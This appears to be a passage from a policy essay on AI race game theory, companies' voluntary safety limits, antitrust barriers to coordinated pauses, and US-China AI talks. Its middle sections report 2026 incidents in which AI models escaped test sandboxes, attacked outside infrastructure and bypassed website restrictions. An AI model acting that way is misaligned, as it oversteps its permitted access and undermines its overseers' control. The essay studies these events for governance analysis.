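| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows what μ is for AI, so these figures are not forecasts. In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability. The weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and if capability matters a lot, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

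Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A leader that knows its closest rival is just behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, while a leader that knows nothing has less reason to. This result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Publishing everyone's capabilities is then safer than letting each team know only its own, unless a small lead still almost guarantees a win. Competitors who learn that they are far apart become more cautious, and this outweighs the added risk from those who learn that they are close.

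Inspections could still help. Cooperation in the repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival is keeping the agreement. The teams in Armstrong's model learn instead how capable their rivals are, and since they choose their precautions only once, they cannot use this to punish anyone. An inspector who confirmed that a system was confined without revealing how capable it was would, in principle, provide the useful information without the dangerous kind.

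### Would everyone be better off under restraint?

In Armstrong's model, if every team took complete precautions, the strongest would still win and no disaster would occur. Precautions hurt a team only by setting it back relative to its rivals, so a rule that slowed every team equally would leave none of them worse off.

Confinement is different because it also shrinks the whole market. Customers are paying billions of dollars for agents they would not buy if the agents could not act. If a developer counts only profit, mutual confinement is probably worth less to it than mutual connection. If the payoff for mutual confinement in the first game is 1.5 instead of 3, both developers still connect, but neither would want an agreement to confine their systems even if somebody could enforce it perfectly, a situation game theorists call Deadlock.

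Developers connect in Deadlock, in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game if they don't trust each other, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which game they are in. Dasdan makes a similar point about a future in which researchers have made advanced AI safe by design. Companies would still race for commercial advantage, but "continued competition alone does not show" that the race would be worse for all of them than restraint. He thinks restraint would probably be better for every developer while AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, but he does not claim to have established this.

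Whether restraint benefits both competitors can depend on the size of the risk. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round by itself is a Deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss whose probability depends on the risks they took. Playing safe is therefore better for both only if the chance of that loss is above about 13%.

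The same reasoning applies to the two developers. We start from the Deadlock version, where mutual confinement has a payoff of 1.5, and again assume that any connection exposes both developers to the same danger.

| Expected cost of the danger to each developer | Game | What would get both to confine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | Only a penalty imposed from outside |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | A penalty, or repeated play with quick enough detection |
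| Above 2.5 | Assurance game | Good reason to expect that the other will confine |

The harm counted here is only the harm to the developers. People outside the companies may suffer much more, so a government can have good reason to require confinement even when every company is in Deadlock.

The developers' beliefs about the danger matter more than its true size. If A puts the danger at 3 points and B puts it at 1, B will connect its system whatever A does. A knows this and connects too, even though both would be better off if both confined their systems. Dasdan proves more generally that a single player who is always tempted to defect can be enough to lead everyone to the bad outcome. The least worried developer may therefore determine what the whole industry does.

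Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, then losing control of it would threaten the winner's own survival, and a rival might start a war to stop the project. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do so, so they think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. That low threshold depends mainly on the 10, which they chose for illustration and did not measure.

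They also describe a case in which trust fails. A state sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if the state holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. On these figures, inspections would change its decision only if they lowered the 20% to below 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, so a state that treats the 20% as fixed underestimates the danger of racing.

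Whether one competitor's restraint holds also depends on whether it can reduce the danger by itself. In the two-developer game it cannot, because the rival's connected system is just as dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, either of which can lower the risk by pausing. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, each pauses without waiting for the other. If the leader is worried and the laggard is less so, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. A developer far ahead of the field may be able to lower the risk alone, since nobody else has a system as dangerous, but one of twenty companies selling similar agents cannot.

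The case for trust is strongest for the most capable systems, because a disaster could plausibly outweigh any commercial gain. It is much weaker for an agent that books train tickets or pays refunds. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will be used throughout the economy. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and no business would depend on it until it succeeded. A rule against connection would have neither advantage, since connected agents are already ordinary commercial products.

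## How AI companies' voluntary limits have fared

If these models are roughly right, a company is likely to keep a voluntary limit (a restriction it places on itself and can lift without legal penalty) as long as it gives up little by doing so. Once keeping the limit means giving up more, the company is likely to loosen it unless its rivals have accepted the same one. AI companies have published such limits since 2023, and in the summer of 2026 several had to decide whether to act on theirs.

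### The written promises

Most of the limits are in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company also promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic (2026) counts among the policy's successes.

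In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise. The third version of the policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

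Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise because of pressure it expected rather than a setback from an actual pause. Its other reasons had less to do with rivals. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the security it had promised for later models may be impossible for any company to achieve without government help.

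Anthropic's remaining commitments to pause depend on its competitors. It will delay development if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have catastrophic risk under control and it needs time to match them. One careless competitor near the front would release Anthropic from both commitments. This resembles the strategy of confining for as long as the other side does, except that Anthropic requires strong evidence and judges it itself. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it isn't obliged to.

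These commitments apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In an amended stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Whether it now has to delay anything depends on its own estimate of how far ahead it is.

The policy has become stricter in some ways and looser in others since 2023:

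| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to meet the strictest safeguards alone | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
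| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Anthropic narrowed the security standard with version 2.2 in the same month that it first put the standard into force. Since then, most of the stricter rules have covered what Anthropic publishes and who reviews it, and don't require the company to stop anything.

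Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the February revision as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

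Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to keeping any model off the internet. Its closest provision recommends that developers monitor or restrict what AI systems do inside the company. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly propose automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models that might begin to undermine human control. Google DeepMind also argues that one company's security measures benefit society much less if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

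OpenAI made the clearest promise to stop, pledging to pause development of any model that reaches "critical", the highest risk tier in its Preparedness Framework, until it can build better controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). However, the framework's April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than that developer.

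Companies had an uneven record even on easier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight pledges from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the low average partly reflects secrecy.

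### The failures of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI system had attacked its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on July 30 it reported that Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also had incidents. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

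OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to confine their models in these tests. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to break the rule, and the company took about three months to discover that its models had broken it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' behaviour and partly to a failure of operational security. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence and, for most evaluations, had checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

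Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*) that his team had seen similar behaviour in 2019, and he accused the big developers of fear-mongering. If he is right that the problem was familiar, the developers have less excuse for not having watched for it.

### Who stopped work, and for how long

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its written framework required, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing development over cyber risks.

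A week later Anthropic took the opposite position, arguing in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards set out there. On August 18 OpenAI said it was pausing some model work and rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause at least partly kept the promise OpenAI had made in that framework.

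OpenAI held Astra back for less than four months. In August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working to make Astra generally available and that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, but OpenAI gave no date at the time. By November it had moved on to an updated version, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

That delay must have cost OpenAI something, but the company was selling its existing agents throughout. *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, published by Transformer, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August, about twice the level at the end of 2025.

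Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, and it paused its own tests more briefly. It also paused for several weeks the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model trains by trial and error. By August 31, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them.

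Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. From April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These decisions came before the July disclosures, and no law required them. But the company had selfish reasons to make them, because it had worked out that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

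When the cybersecurity tests resumed, they ran by default in a sandbox with no internet access, and testers had to verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic allowed exceptions for tests that needed the internet. In October it cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The cut is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

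Anthropic tightened a limit about six weeks after resuming its tests, although its competitors didn't have to do the same. This is evidence that voluntary limits can get stronger as well as weaker. But this kind of limit puts a company at the least competitive disadvantage, because customers don't buy evaluations. On the five-level scale, Anthropic moved its tests down from level 4, where a system acts online, but kept its products there. It had a reason to treat the two differently, because it often tests models with their cyber safeguards reduced but sells them with the safeguards on.

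Anthropic has voluntarily limited a product at least once. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the cybersecurity risk. It released a safer version about two months later, in June. Holding the model back presumably cost Anthropic some sales. Customers also lost access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, but that was to comply with US export controls.

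### The case for connecting the tests

Besides sales, the need for realistic tests also creates pressure against confinement. After the July disclosures, cybersecurity specialists began to debate whether to connect test sandboxes to the internet on purpose. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and hosted some of the tests that went wrong. He told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. He and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet.

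Lahav's argument has some force, because a developer that tests a model only offline and then sells it with web access will discover some of the model's behaviour only after customers start using it. But testers could instead build realistic copies of websites and company networks inside a sandbox, as they already do for simpler exercises, though the copies would miss things. The argument is strongest for a final test shortly before release, when the developer is about to connect the model to the web anyway.

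The pace of AI development is the other source of pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and argued for the February revision, said that stopping governments from stealing model weights would take "extreme" steps. According to Transformer, he did not think a company could take them any time soon and still develop AI at high speed. He was talking about theft, but some of the same security measures also help contain an AI. The AI Security Institute gave a similar explanation for its own incident. It said it had not built the internet controls it should have because models were improving so quickly that it prioritized harder evaluations. The institute sells nothing, so commercial motives can't fully explain why organizations that have to keep up with the newest models are short of time for containment.

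### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

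The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI. They do not call for a slowdown now, and they set no threshold at which one should begin. The statement does not cover confinement or internet access, so a developer could fully support it and still connect new agents to the web.

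Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, accused the signatories of understating the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the text was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) is more cynical, arguing that supporting a coordinated slowdown lets the companies look like champions of safety without having to do much.

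Although signing required almost no sacrifice from the companies, the request is slightly better evidence of sincerity than an executive's promise to pause if everyone else does. A company that planned to cheat on an agreement would have little reason to ask for tools that could expose it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against delay in an August essay, writing that "delaying releases by even a month may cede America's lead". He considers it a mistake to treat AI as so dangerous that only a few should control it, and wants to deliver "superintelligence to everyone". He accepts some oversight, however, and proposes that companies give the government early versions of new models to review during training.

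Zuckerberg's claim about a one-month delay looks too strong. The research organisation SecureBio estimated in August that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 was about 8.1 months behind the leading closed models in biology. That estimate covers only one field, but it implies that a one-month delay would use up about an eighth of the lead. If companies delay every release by a month but continue development, the loss doesn't grow with each model. Zuckerberg has a better argument against pausing development itself, because each pause would reduce the lead further.

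Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California wanted the companies to move faster than the employees had asked. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would verify it. The legislators expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they do not see the framework as a substitute for legislation such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which was then before Congress.

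Anthropic had come close to this position a few days earlier, when it wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) also wanted such a mechanism in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and complained that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Would an agreement be legal?

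Anthropic's word "lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues.

Each company is free to pause by itself, but an agreement among companies to pause could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output without asking whether it had good effects. If the leading developers agreed not to sell agents that can act online, a customer who wanted one could argue that they had made such an agreement. Companies that break the law risk criminal fines, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

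A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself is harmful, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. AI developers who agreed to hold back a profitable product because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

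Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow development. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, which would have left the public with dirtier air. The carmakers settled the case without a trial. An AI pacing agreement could protect the leading companies from newcomers, whatever its members intended.

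Some kinds of coordination carry much less legal risk. The July statement itself carries little, because companies and their employees may jointly petition the government. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against the harm to competition, so the developers could probably defend a common rule to test new models in an offline sandbox before release. An agreement to keep products permanently confined, or to limit how fast each company develops its models, would be much harder to defend.

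Developers could submit a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Even if the department said no, it could change its position later, and private plaintiffs could still sue. An exemption from Congress would protect developers more reliably. The five state legislators can't grant one, so companies that accepted their invitation would still bear the legal risk.

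## Why governments connect AI to industry and weapons, and what they have agreed to limit

Congress could protect AI developers that agree among themselves to confine their systems, and any government could go further and require its companies to do so. But governments also benefit from connecting AI to industry and weapons. AI can make a country richer by running factories and more powerful by flying drones, so a state that confined its AI would give up some of these benefits itself.

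### Robots and agents as industrial policy

In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, called for smart devices and agents to reach a usage rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Agents are at level 4, where a system acts online, so a rule of permanent confinement would forbid the agents this plan promotes.

The targets for embodied AI are older. The 2023 guidelines on humanoid robots from China's industry ministry called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. In March 2025 the premier named embodied AI in his annual work report for the first time. The same month, the government announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which it expects to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over twenty years. Robots will get only part of that, and much of the money is supposed to come from local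 governments and private investors. The government has also tried to restrain the industry. In November 2025 its main planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them nearly identical, and that a bubble could form.

The American government has relied more on removing obstacles. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for investment in robots, drones and self-driving cars but sets no production target or budget for them. The only sandboxes it recommends are regulatory ones, where companies can "rapidly deploy and test AI tools". The larger sums are in the defence budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and gave them their own budget line for the first time.

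China and the United States would lose different things under a confinement rule. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. That was more than the rest of the world combined and over eight times the American number. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements without advanced AI, so the rule would not affect them today, but they give China more to gain from AI that can control machines. American companies earn billions from agents that work online. A ban on level 5 alone would therefore probably hurt China more, while a ban that started at level 4 would hurt American companies badly. Negotiators would have to settle that difference before they could agree on the level at which a ban should start.

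### Weapons

Armies have a reason to connect AI that factory owners lack, because an opponent is trying to cut the link between the machine and its operator. A pilot steers an ordinary small drone by radio and loses control of it when the enemy jams the signal. In Ukraine, both armies have responded with drones whose software can follow a target over the last stretch without a pilot. Both have also flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep a person in control and are immune to radio jamming. But a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and the drone still needs a pilot, who cannot steer a hundred at once.

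The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. This is only a plan, and the date could slip. But once the command has a budget and staff, anyone who wants to keep AI away from weapons will have to argue with an organisation created to combine them.

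American policy already allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires them to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state can punish a company for limiting how its AI is used. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reports that the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind such designations mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging military equipment. The laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier and can also bar other contractors from using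 its products in military work.

The courts have reached conflicting results, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

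The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because a commander who depends on a model in combat needs to know that the supplier won't change or withdraw it during an operation. But the Pentagon could have met that need by buying from another supplier, and the designation went further by marking Anthropic as a danger to other military suppliers.

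Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of Claude, which the military could otherwise connect as it liked. Although this was not an attempt to confine Claude, the majority's reasoning matters for confinement. To limit a model's connections after selling it, a developer must keep some control, for example by blocking certain tools or cutting off a customer who breaks the terms. Under this ruling, a military customer can treat such control as a reason to reject the supplier. The ruling covers government purchasing, so a bank or hospital could still accept the same terms.

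The lost contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the loss of business from other military contractors may be larger. Even a moderate penalty could change the decision of a company that was close to confining its AI. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer gets 5 points if both developers confine their AI and 4 if it alone connects, so it confines if it trusts its rival. If its government takes away 2 points for confining, it gets only 3 when both confine, so it connects even if it fully trusts its rival.

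The same government has also forced Anthropic to hold products back, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington mainly wants to decide who may use the most capable systems and for what, and has no general preference for or against restraint.

### The case for racing

Well before that dispute, politicians and companies were citing rivals to justify connecting AI to industry and weapons. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing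 to China. The moratorium did not become law.

These speakers have obvious interests, but the argument does not depend on their sincerity. Suppose the United States confines its AI and China does not. Chinese agents can then search foreign networks for weaknesses at any hour, while an American system may only write advice for a person to read. The defender is at level 2 and the attacker at level 4. A similar gap would open between drones that need a pilot and drones that do not. The American rule would remove the danger from American systems but not from Chinese ones, and it would leave the United States with fewer means of defence. The argument holds even if China is not reckless, because Washington cannot verify whether Beijing is keeping a similar rule.

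US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November 2026. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that Chinese systems would take over the work if American ones were withdrawn. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the US-China talks, reports that Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models, about three times the American total. A year earlier, American models had handled 76% of the traffic. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its users can evidently change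 suppliers within months.

### Does deregulation bring security?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing for security, and asks whether deregulation would make them secure. He thinks it would do so only if three things were true: the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows companies down, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

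On the first condition, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up permanent safeguards for a lead that lasts only months. According to Huxiu, the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7%, with the best American model scoring 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464.

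Such percentages exaggerate how close the two sides are. The points come from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing how the models compare. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 55% of the time, which is weak evidence of which model is better at breaking into a network or flying a drone. The lead has also been more durable than Abiri's phrase suggests. Chinese developers catch up with each American model within months, but by then the Americans usually have a newer one.

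The American advantage in chips may last longer. According to Reuters, Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. This partly supports Abiri's argument, because a lead in chips does not depend on skipping safety tests.

Abiri's evidence that regulation does little to hold back industry is hard to apply to confinement. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. However, a carmaker that meets an emissions standard can still sell cars. The comparison is reasonable for a rule that requires testing before release, but not for permanent confinement, where legal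 clarity would not replace the lost sales.

Abiri's argument is strongest on the remaining condition. He argues that deregulation makes a country less safe at every stage, first through cyberattacks and automated disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems nobody can control. Since these dangers cross borders, each country that deregulates makes every country more vulnerable. The containment failures disclosed in July 2026 fit this argument, because American developers' systems did the damage without any foreign rival's involvement.

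Abiri's argument gives governments good reason to require testing before release, even while rivals race, but much less reason to keep every system in a sandbox permanently unless their rivals do the same. Even if deregulation makes a country less safe, confining only its own AI might not make it safer, because it would remain exposed to systems that others had connected. Governments would need an agreement to get their rivals to confine their systems too.

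### What rivals have agreed

The United States and China made three relevant commitments between September and November 2026, and a larger group of states made a fourth at the United Nations.

| Commitment | Is it binding? | What can others check? | Does it touch confinement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | No | Whether meetings take place | Not yet, though testing before release was on the American agenda |
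| US-China incident channel | No | Almost nothing, since no definition of an incident is public | Indirectly, if governments have to report escapes |
| Human involvement in major military action | No published text | Nothing | Barely, since AI could still control weapons |
| UN work on autonomous weapons | Only the decision to draft rules | Whether experts produce a text | Possibly, for weapons at level 5 |

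#### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the dialogue and the channel during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council descriptions, which use nearly the same words. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the channel is for incidents. The one obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text requires anyone to limit a system. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

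China and the United States had already held a first round of AI talks as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Linking the talks to trade gives them a regular schedule but may also make them fragile, since a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them too. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

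In mid-November, public materials still did not name the channel's staff, define a reportable incident or explain what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent broke out of a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, a quick call might prevent retaliation, but it would come after the confinement had failed.

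Chinese proposals for the channel went further. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Under such a rule, a government would probably have to report an escape from a sandbox, which would give it a reason to ask whether its companies' sandboxes work.

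Even this version would rely on each side to report its own incidents. Companies can miss an incident for months, as Anthropic did, and a government cannot report what it has not heard about. A government may also prefer to stay silent, because alerting a rival reveals what its own systems can do. If the channel is quiet, outsiders cannot tell whether the sandboxes held or someone chose not to report an incident.

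#### The November talks

Ahead of the next round, Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have come closer to confinement than anything agreed in September. Trump had then been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same article.

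Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to write an action plan for the overall relationship. Neither account mentions a decision on testing, the alert threshold or the channel's staff, so the public result on AI was a statement of shared concern.

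Five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be the first of the three confinement rules, testing in a sandbox before release, which neither government has publicly offered to accept as an international duty.

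#### Human control of military AI

After he returned, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", Reuters reports. The first rule is broader and would cover a drone's choice of target, while under the second a general could order an attack and leave every later choice to the drones. Bessent's last version, that no major operation should start without human involvement, is closer to the second rule.

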